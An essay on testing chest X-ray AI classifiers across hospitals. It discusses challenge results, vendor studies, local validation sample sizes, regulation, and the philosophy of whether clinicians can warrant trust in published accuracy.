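A public competition lets outsiders compare methods on the same images. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which teams received 142,928 training images from Alicante with labels derived from reports. The first task was to recognize 30 findings on 1,400 other images from Alicante, with labels that radiologists had reviewed. It therefore tested classifiers on rare findings and against better labels, but not at a new hospital.

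The winning entry had a mean AUC of 0.926, but with the threshold fixed at 50%, its mean sensitivity was only 30%. The third-place entry had a lower AUC (0.883) but a higher sensitivity (51%).

The organizers also shifted every test image by 10% of its size, enlarged or shrank it by 10%, and added noise to about half of the images. The winning model's sensitivity fell from 30% to 19%, and its mean average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over findings) fell from 0.585 to 0.529. Radiographs from the same hospital could plausibly vary this much in position and size.

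The ranking gives mixed support to pretraining on radiographs. The winner had pretrained on radiographs from Boston, but the fourth-placed team, which started from Ark+, a foundation model pretrained on more than 700,000 chest radiographs, finished behind a team that started from a model pretrained on everyday photographs. About 60% of the winner's lead over the runner-up also comes from two rare findings, emphysema and hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), and so rests on little data. The winner had perfect average precision for both, while the runner-up scored 0.12 for emphysema and near zero for hydropneumothorax.

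The second task did involve another hospital. Teams had to recognize six findings, such as goiter and scoliosis, for which they had received no training labels. The leading entries compared each image's encoding with the encoding of a written description of the finding. The organizers tested them on 305 images from Alicante and 79 from the NIH.

| Entry | Average precision, Alicante | Average precision, NIH | AUC, Alicante | AUC, NIH |
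|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| Second | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| Third | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

Average precision was higher at the NIH for all three, but Dong and colleagues warn against concluding that the change of hospital did no harm. They searched NIH reports for the rare findings and kept only the 79 of 159 candidates that radiologists confirmed, which may have favored typical examples. The mix of findings also differed, with scoliosis in 80% of the Alicante images and 35% of the NIH images.

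The results give further reasons for caution. Two of the three entries had a lower AUC at the NIH. Only one NIH image showed osteopenia (low bone density), so that image determined a sixth of each entry's average. Every NIH image showed exactly one of the six findings, so the test included no patients without a finding and measured how well a network could tell rare findings apart. However, the first two radiologists had disagreed about 49 of the 79 selected cases, so the cases were not all obvious.

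The same organizers were more confident in a shorter account, *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, which concluded that large-scale pretraining on images and text significantly reduces the usual drop in performance on unseen findings. The fuller paper also reports that such pretraining helps, but it describes generalization to new findings as limited.

### Products in use

Products already on the market offer more direct evidence. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a study of 494,688 routine radiographs from 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Daniel Kvak, chief technology officer of the vendor Carebot, presented the study. AI software analyzed every image between January 2025 and August 2026, whatever the reason for the examination. Radiologists then reviewed the images, and an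 outside panel also checked those the software had flagged.

Follow-up of 4,288 selected examinations found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers, or one for every 21 patients followed up. Nearly half of the patients with age data were younger than 55 or older than 75, outside the age limits of the Czech screening program. The software benefited these patients across four countries, and the benefit may be large.

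The count does not reveal how many cancers the software missed, so its sensitivity remains unknown:

209 / (209 + missed).

The study would have found the same 209 cancers whether the software missed 50, for a sensitivity of 81%, or 300, for a sensitivity of 41%. To learn how many it missed, researchers would have to follow the roughly 490,000 patients who were not selected, for instance through cancer registries. Radiologists might also have found some of the 209 without the software, so the count doesn't measure what the software added.

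The total also cannot show whether the software worked equally well at every hospital. If the 209 cancers were spread evenly over the 41 hospitals, each would find about five. About one hospital in nine would then find two or fewer by chance alone, so a hospital where the software worked half as well would not stand out.

Another vendor, Aidoc, has compared radiology reports written with and without First Read, its software for drafting complete reports, which it still classes as investigational. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) gives Aidoc's preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialists who did not know which reports had involved the software found probable clinically important discrepancies in 3.3% of chest X-ray reports written with it and 4.8% of those written without it. The blinding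 makes the comparison more credible, but an overall average can hide harm at a particular hospital or with a particular type of machine.

Vendors have an interest in good results, so hospitals need tests by people who do not sell the product. In one such test, a German evaluation by Kromrey and colleagues, specialists rejected most of one commercial program's pneumonia findings. To choose between products, a hospital would have to run them on the same patients with the same reference labels, because published sensitivities from different studies reflect differences in patients and labels as well as software.

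### How a hospital can run its own test

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) divides the introduction of an AI tool into four phases. The hospital first tests the tool offline on its own data. Next, it releases the tool to a limited group of users before extending it to everyone. It then assesses whether the tool is worth having, and continues to monitor its performance.

A silent run comes between the offline test and the first use. The classifier scores each new radiograph as it arrives, but the people treating the patients don't see the scores. This tests every step from X-ray machine to result, and can expose faults that a test on curated archive images would miss, such as a filter that passes lateral views to a classifier meant for frontal ones.

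Hiding the classifier's results from radiologists during a trial also keeps the labels independent of those results. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares AI results with labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. The ACR says the registry covers pneumothorax and pleural effusion, among other uses. This method is cheap enough to run continuously, but the labels are not independent if radiologists see the AI result and write it into their reports.

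Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax and the classifier misses 20 of them, while radiologists working alone would report all 100. If the radiologists see the classifier's output and accept a third of its misses, their reports contain 93 cases. Measured against those reports, the classifier's sensitivity rises from 80% to 86%, and it would rise further if radiologists accepted more of the misses. A hospital can avoid this by having radiologists label the test images without seeing the classifier's output, and by using CT or laboratory results where it has them.

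The test should include the kinds of images and patients for which the hospital will use the classifier. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, recommends local images of varying quality from different manufacturers, machine models and protocols. It also advises practices to agree on criteria for acceptable performance in the relevant groups of patients before they look at the results. Otherwise a hospital that has already paid for a product may be tempted to accept any result.

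Brady and colleagues say that a hospital that can't run a full local test should at least compare its patients and equipment with those in the manufacturer's test. They also suggest asking how often each likely error will happen, whether staff will notice and correct it, and what harm it will cause if they don't. By these criteria, a missed edema is worse than an absurd false alarm, even if it happens less often.

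The hospital has to repeat the test after changes to the software or equipment. Brady and colleagues describe an update to a commercial breast screening tool that substantially changed the share of women it recalled, so users had to adjust the threshold. Running the new version on a fixed set of old cases would reveal such a change. The hospital also needs recent cases to detect the effect of a new X-ray machine, because the old images stay the same. Brady and colleagues recommend a re-evaluation at least once a year, and label-free monitoring can prompt an earlier one.

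### How many radiographs a test needs

Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity *p* of about 0.80 and wants a 95% confidence interval that extends no more than *d* = 0.05 to either side. The number of positive cases it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025 ≈ 246.

Only patients with the disease count toward sensitivity, so the number of radiographs needed is 246 divided by the disease frequency. The table uses the pneumonia frequencies at Mount Sinai and the NIH. It also shows how long collection would take at 20 images a day and at 130 a day, the rate at the three Trillium sites in Canada.

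| Disease frequency | Radiographs needed | At 130 a day | At 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.2% | 720 | 6 days | 5 weeks |
| 1.2% | 20,500 | 5 months | 2.8 years |

At the lower frequency, a small hospital might well replace an X-ray machine before the test was complete. Each finding and each group of patients also needs its own 246 positive cases. Even with 246 sick women and 246 sick men, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about seven percentage points, too large to reliably detect the three-point gap that Yang and colleagues found in Boston.

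A hospital can save labeling work by concentrating on the images the classifier flags. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of the 20,500 radiographs, it flags about 2,220, including 197 of the 246 with pneumonia. The other 49 are among the 18,280 unflagged images. If radiologists label all the flagged images and a random 3,000 of the rest, they can expect to find eight of the missed cases. Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of 49 missed cases, but chance could move this estimate to between about 15 and 83, and the estimated sensitivity to between 70% and 93%. The hospital would label only a quarter of the images, but the uncertainty in its sensitivity estimate would be more than twice as large as if it had labeled them all.

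The hospital could instead search its records for 246 confirmed cases and add a sample of healthy patients. This is quick, but somebody would already have recognized these cases, as with the NIH images in the CXR-LT challenge, so the measured sensitivity could be too high.

Detecting a severe failure takes far fewer cases. Given 20 positive cases, a classifier with 80% sensitivity would find 16 on average. If the hospital rejects any classifier that finds fewer than 12, it will wrongly reject one with 80% sensitivity about 1% of the time and wrongly accept one with 40% sensitivity about 6% of the time. If 1.2% of radiographs are positive, collecting 20 cases takes about 1,670 radiographs, or two weeks at Trillium's rate. The network that flagged one in 121 cases of edema at Stanford would almost certainly have failed this test.

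### Professional guidance and legal duties

In its practice parameter, approved in 2026, the ACR advises each practice to form a group to oversee AI, keep an inventory of the tools in use, test them locally, and monitor their accuracy, calibration and results in subgroups. It also advises practices to record when radiologists override a tool and to decide in advance who may switch it off. Before using a tool meant for adults on children, practices should test it on children's images.

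These recommendations are advisory, and the document explicitly says that they do not set a legal standard of care. The ACR already recognizes departments that follow a similar list of steps. AuntMinnie's conference report *SIIM* describes plans for a formal accreditation program, which the ACR's council is expected to consider in spring 2027.

US law places most duties on manufacturers, which must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices. However, a missed edema will go unreported if nobody notices it. As of January 2024, Brady and colleagues knew of no specific requirement that manufacturers track an AI tool's long-term accuracy. The ACR notes that the FDA does not currently regulate imaging foundation models that produce a general reading instead of performing one task, and that no company markets them for patient care in the United States. The ACR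 recommends extra oversight for practices that use AI outside FDA regulation, including models they built themselves.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to collect and review data on their devices after sale. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will also require providers to analyze performance throughout a system's lifetime and users such as hospitals to monitor its operation according to the manufacturer's instructions. Neither of these added duties requires testing the system on a hospital's own patients before first use.

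These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which should include medical devices. If a European hospital installs a chest radiograph classifier in 2027, the AI Act will therefore probably not yet require anyone to monitor it.

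## The argument over whether clinicians can trust the result

If no law requires hospitals to test a classifier on their own patients, clinicians may have little to go on except the accuracy its maker published. Philosophers of medicine disagree about what it means to trust a classifier, and whether the published accuracy is enough depends partly on the answer.

Clinicians rely on a classifier when they let its output change their decisions. Trust usually means more than this. *Before and beyond trust* gives a typical philosophical definition, in which one person trusts another to do something if they believe the other has the necessary knowledge and skill, and goodwill toward them.

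### What it means to trust a classifier

Hatherley argues in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again, but it would be odd to say he trusts her. A patient with a chronic illness does trust the family doctor who has treated him for 15 years. On the accounts of trust Hatherley reviews, the doctor cares about the patient's interests or has taken on an obligation to him. A classifier has no motives, and people would blame a fatal misdiagnosis on its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital rather than on the classifier itself.

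Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust allows medical AI to be trustworthy. The dispute is partly about what "trust" means, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. A clinician who agrees with Hatherley still has to judge when an output such as "pneumonia, 87%" is reliable enough to act on.

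In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that physicians are justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Evidence of reliability can come from comparing outputs with known answers, checking that results are not artifacts of the model, past successes and failures in use, and expert judgment. They point out that reliability varies between institutions. For example, Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

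Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, asks how wide a range of cases a record of reliability should cover. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of patients across ten hospitals, for 70% at an eleventh, and for 55% of the portable images there. A clinician reading a portable image at the eleventh hospital needs the 55% figure, although it is based on the fewest cases.

Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief in an algorithm's result does not settle what a physician should do. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, one physician who believes the prediction may give antibiotics immediately, while another who also believes it may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

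Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust by what the user expects, which they call a contract. Here the contract might be "finds 80% of pneumonia cases among our patients". A classifier is trustworthy if it can meet the contract, and clinicians trust it if they believe it can and accept the risk of being wrong. Their trust is warranted only if the classifier's trustworthiness caused it. One could test this by secretly making the classifier worse and seeing whether trust falls. If clinicians trust the classifier because of its polished interface, their trust will not fall, which shows that the trust was unwarranted. A good test result can produce warranted trust, but only if the test cases resemble the ones clinicians will see.

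*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) builds on both accounts and treats trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, which makes it a matter of degree. A radiologist who reads every image before looking at the classifier's output needs less assurance than one who skips the images it labels normal.

These accounts imply a practical minimum standard for clinicians, which is that trust in a result is warranted if there are good reasons to expect acceptable error rates for similar patients at the same hospital.

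### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on published accuracy can be put as follows.

1. Reliance on a classifier's result is warranted only if the clinician has good reason to expect acceptable error rates for the patients at hand.
2. Published accuracy gives that reason only if the hospital does not differ in ways that matter from the hospitals where the maker tested the classifier.
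3. Hospitals often do differ in such ways.
4. When they do, neither the classifier's outputs, nor monitoring software, nor the clinicians who use it reliably reveal the difference.

Published accuracy alone therefore does not warrant reliance.

The argument depends on the fourth premise more than it may seem to. Suppose a classifier fails badly at one hospital in four. If a warning appeared at 95% of the hospitals where it failed and at only 5% of the others, a hospital that had seen no warning could put the chance of failure at about 2%. Published accuracy and the absence of a warning would then be a good reason to rely on the classifier. If warnings appeared at only 30% of the failing hospitals and still at 5% of the others, the chance of failure at a hospital that had seen no warning would be about 20%.

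Pooch and colleagues similarly concluded from their experiment that it is ideal to validate a model on new data from each center that will use it, because both the images and the frequency of each finding may differ there.

Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, argue for the stronger conclusion that published performance, regulatory clearance and hospital adoption, even together, do not warrant relying on the output for an individual patient, because accuracy figures describe populations. This argument seems too strong, since it would also rule out relying on a blood test, whose accuracy is measured in populations too. If 80% of similar patients with this score at this hospital had pneumonia, a clinician has good reason to expect pneumonia in the next such patient. The four premises need only the weaker claim that the published figure may describe the wrong population.

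### Drugs, laboratory tests and colleagues

Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody has tested at their hospital and act on laboratory results without checking the analyzer. If the first premise ruled out these practices, it would also exclude most of medicine.

Clinicians can have good reason to trust a result without checking it themselves, because someone else may have done the checking. A drug's maker controls the composition of a tablet, which is the same in every hospital. The maker of a classifier does not control the images it receives, because they come from the hospital's own machines. Laboratory tests are a closer comparison, since samples and analyzers also vary, but laboratories check how the tests perform. In the United States, a laboratory has to verify the performance of all but the simplest tests before it reports patients' results, and laboratories regularly run control samples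 with known values.

Hanhart and Zohar also compare classifiers with drugs. A prescriber doesn't need to know how a manufacturer synthesizes a drug, but must know its indications, contraindications and harms. A clinician who has only a published AUC has no list of contraindications, and so doesn't know, for example, whether the classifier works on portable images.

A harder version of the objection is that clinicians accept reports from radiologists whose reasoning they cannot inspect and whose error rates they have never seen. Hanhart and Zohar reply that a colleague can answer questions and bear responsibility, and that a radiologist's errors are mostly unrelated from one patient to the next. A model tends to fail on whole groups of patients, at every hospital that runs it. A radiologist who moves to a new hospital can also notice that the images look paler there and adjust, which a classifier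 with fixed weights cannot do.

### Success at many hospitals

The second premise looks too strict if a classifier has already worked at many different hospitals. If it had acceptable error rates at all of 20 hospitals chosen at random from a larger group, one could be 95% confident that it fails at no more than about 14% of the hospitals in that group. With 60 hospitals, that figure would fall to about 5%. After enough such results, a clinician at another hospital in the group has good reason to rely on the classifier, even if nobody has tested it there.

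This is the best objection to the argument, and it partly succeeds, because a local test is not the only possible reason to trust the result. Brady and colleagues accept something like this objection when they write that a hospital whose patients and equipment resemble those in the maker's test may rely on the reported figures "with some confidence".

But the calculation requires separate results from each hospital, and makers often publish only totals, as in the study of Carebot's software at 41 hospitals. It also requires the next hospital to be like a random draw from the same group. Large research and teaching hospitals supplied most of the public radiograph datasets, so success at those hospitals is weaker evidence of how a model will perform at a small rural clinic.

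A model still needs wide testing even if many hospitals use it. Hanhart and Zohar cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals installed to warn of sepsis from patients' records. In an external validation, it had an AUC of 0.63 and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that even good results at every hospital can mislead if the hospitals' X-rays share a shortcut, such as chest drains in patients already treated for a pneumothorax.

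### Rankings that survive the move

Someone could accept the first two premises and doubt the third. AUC fell by an average of 0.064 between the four public datasets, the competition classifiers from Stanford lost nothing on average at the NIH, and most findings transferred well to the veterans' hospitals. On this evidence, a classifier usually still ranks patients reasonably well at a new site.

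Clinicians act on flags and percentages, so differences that leave a network's ranking of radiographs intact can still matter. The NIH-trained network that kept an AUC of 0.83 for edema at Stanford flagged only one of 121 edema cases. Flags are also wrong more often where the disease is rarer.

The objection does show that "often" is vague. Nobody has tested classifiers at a representative sample of hospitals, so the share of hospitals with a harmful shift is unknown. Researchers also ran most of these networks with thresholds from the source hospital, but a commercial supplier may adjust the threshold during installation. The third premise is defensible if it means that harmful differences are common enough to plan for, but the evidence does not show that they occur at most hospitals.

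### Errors that someone catches

The fourth premise may seem to leave out the combined effect of safeguards. Low confidence scores identify some wrong results, and radiologists overrule others. If each of these two safeguards independently caught half of the errors, only a quarter would reach the patient.

The two checks are unlikely to be independent. A confident wrong answer passes the first check and can also mislead the reader, since the radiologists in Yu and colleagues' experiment moved furthest from the truth when the prediction was furthest off. Radiologists can also catch some errors without discovering a shift. A radiologist who corrects three false alarms in a morning does not know whether the classifier is performing as published or much worse, because some false alarms are expected even at the published error rate.

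Monitoring software compares a hospital's new images with its earlier ones, so it will miss any difference from the source that already existed when the hospital installed the classifier. To detect that difference, the hospital would need reference images or scores from the source, and even those would not show whether the diagnoses had changed.

Clinicians may also be reassured when the classifier agrees with them. Hanhart and Zohar warn that agreement can make clinicians more certain without adding evidence, and that nobody looks into the cases where the two agree. Agreement is informative if the radiologist records a reading before seeing the classifier's answer and the classifier does better than chance at that hospital. If the radiologist has already seen the answer, agreement may only show that the answer was persuasive. Hanhart and Zohar recommend that trainees record their own reading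 before they see the output.

The remaining part of the objection limits the premise to safeguards that work without knowing the diagnoses. Testing a classifier on twenty cases with confirmed diagnoses would usually expose a severe failure, so the premise supports local testing but gives no reason to reject classifiers altogether.

### Where no radiologist is available

The comparison so far has been with a radiologist, but many clinics don't have one. In those clinics, a classifier that has lost much of its accuracy may still be the best available way to read a chest radiograph.

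Suppose 1,000 patients come to such a clinic and 100 have pneumonia. Without an X-ray reading, a health worker treats 60 of those 100 and unnecessarily treats 200 of the other 900. The classifier's published figures imply that using it would lead to treatment for 85 of the 100 and unnecessary treatment for 90 of the 900. If domain shift changes those numbers to 70 and 150, using the classifier still results in fewer missed cases and fewer unnecessary treatments than relying on the health worker alone. An error rate that would be unacceptable in a teaching hospital could therefore be acceptable here, so the first premise has to define "acceptable" relative to the care patients would otherwise receive.

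The clinic still needs a reason to think the loss is no worse than that. If the classifier finds only 30 of the 100 cases, it does more harm than good unless unnecessary treatment is very costly, and the clinic cannot tell from the published figures which situation it is in. DeGrave and colleagues note that researchers wanted COVID-19 detectors partly for places that lacked laboratory tests. Some of those detectors relied mostly on shortcuts, and a false negative could have sent an infectious patient home. A clinic without a radiologist also has nobody to notice the classifier's mistakes. The clinic may still be right to use the classifier, but it should check at least a small number of results against later diagnoses or a distant specialist's readings.

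### A hospital that is lucky

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier because of its published accuracy and never tests it. By chance, the hospital's machines, patients and disease frequencies closely match those of the source hospital. The classifier is as accurate as published, and the clinicians who rely on it make better decisions.

The clinicians' trust is well placed in one sense. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Jacovi and colleagues would call the clinicians' trust unwarranted, because it would have been just as strong if the classifier had failed there. They add that such trust "will not be betrayed", which is true as long as nothing changes.

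Ferrario and Loi compare a case of this kind to a Gettier case, in which someone has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck, as when a person reads the correct time from a stopped clock. A strict reliabilist would be more generous, because on that view a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whatever the believer knows about the process. But this again raises Buijsman's question of which process to judge. Relying on this classifier at this hospital is a reliable process, but the hospital actually followed a less reliable policy of relying on any classifier with good published figures. If four hospitals follow that policy and the classifier fails at one of them, all four had the same evidence.

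### Two hospitals with the same accuracy

If a classifier finds 80% of pneumonia cases at each of two hospitals, but only one hospital has checked it on 20 confirmed cases, patients at both get equally accurate results. It is therefore fair to ask what the check was for.

The test changed what the staff can reasonably believe. Suppose again that the classifier fails at one hospital in four, and that it finds only 40% of cases where it fails. Before any test, both hospitals should put the chance of failure at 25%. Few failing classifiers reach the earlier pass mark of 12 cases out of 20, so a pass lowers that chance to about 2%.

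If the classifier had been failing, the first hospital's check would probably have revealed it, while the second hospital would have kept using the classifier. By the criterion that Jacovi and colleagues propose, only the first hospital's trust depends on how well the classifier works. The first hospital would lose most of this advantage if it replaced its X-ray machines without repeating the check, because its result applies only to the old equipment.

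### Whether common shifts weaken trust where none has occurred

In a standard example from epistemology, a traveler looks at a real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. The traveler sees well and correctly believes it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that the traveler knows this, because looking at most of the neighboring buildings in the same way would have led to a false belief. A clinician is in a similar position at a hospital where the classifier happens to be accurate. The classifier's failures at other hospitals weaken the evidence that it is accurate at this one, even though they do not make it less accurate there.

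Doubt about whether a classifier is working can have little effect on a single result. If 10% of patients have pneumonia and the classifier's specificity is 90%, an unflagged patient has a 2.4% chance of pneumonia if the classifier works and a 6.9% chance if it is failing. A clinician who does not know which is true should estimate about 3.6%. In many cases, the difference between 2.4% and 3.6% would not change the decision.

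The stakes are larger for the hospital, because the same uncertainty about the classifier applies to every patient. Among 1,000 patients with pneumonia, a working classifier misses 200 and a failing one misses 600. The hospital has one or the other, so the misses do not average out over the year. Knowing that shifts are common is therefore a stronger reason for a hospital to test the classifier than for a clinician to disregard any particular result.

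If a classifier has done well in a local test, reports of failures elsewhere should have little effect on a clinician's trust in it. A clinician who still ignores the classifier because of those reports loses the benefit of a tool that works, an error that Jacovi and colleagues call disuse.

### What the maker, the hospital and the clinician can know

No single party has all the information that warranted trust requires. The maker knows which hospitals supplied the training data, how accuracy varied among the test sites, and what errors its customers have reported. It usually does not know how common pneumonia is at a new customer's hospital or when that hospital will replace an X-ray machine. Brady and colleagues object that makers often give a single accuracy figure without a range and omit the conditions under which the product fails. They also want every maker to name a contact to whom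 clinicians can report unexpected errors. Hanhart and Zohar observe that without such a channel, a clinician who overrules a model whose parameters are fixed corrects only that decision.

The hospital knows its own machines and patients, and it can compare the classifier's results with later diagnoses. Only the hospital can run a local test, but Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess the accuracy of their AI tools. Hanhart and Zohar suggest that before a hospital buys a product, it should also ask what a clinician who doubts a result can do about it.

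Clinicians have information about the patient that the classifier lacks, such as a fever that began yesterday or a drain that a surgeon has just inserted. They also see odd results first, but they cannot calculate sensitivity from memory. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* recommends that frontline staff report suspected shifts, a governance committee review them, and the developers help with regular monitoring. One of its examples is a program for predicting hip fractures that relied on the scanner model and the technician. A radiographer might well suspect this problem before a committee did.

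Patients depend on the clinician, the hospital and the classifier's maker without being able to check any of them. Ferrario and Loi suggest that a patient trusts the classifier and the clinician together, and that this trust is reasonable only if the clinician does not trust the classifier completely. A clinician can meet that condition by looking at the image and considering the patient's symptoms. A clinician who does both may still miss a case if the classifier fails on portable images and neither the hospital nor the maker has warned of it. The hospital could have prevented that error by testing the classifier, and the maker could have prevented it by disclosing the problem.
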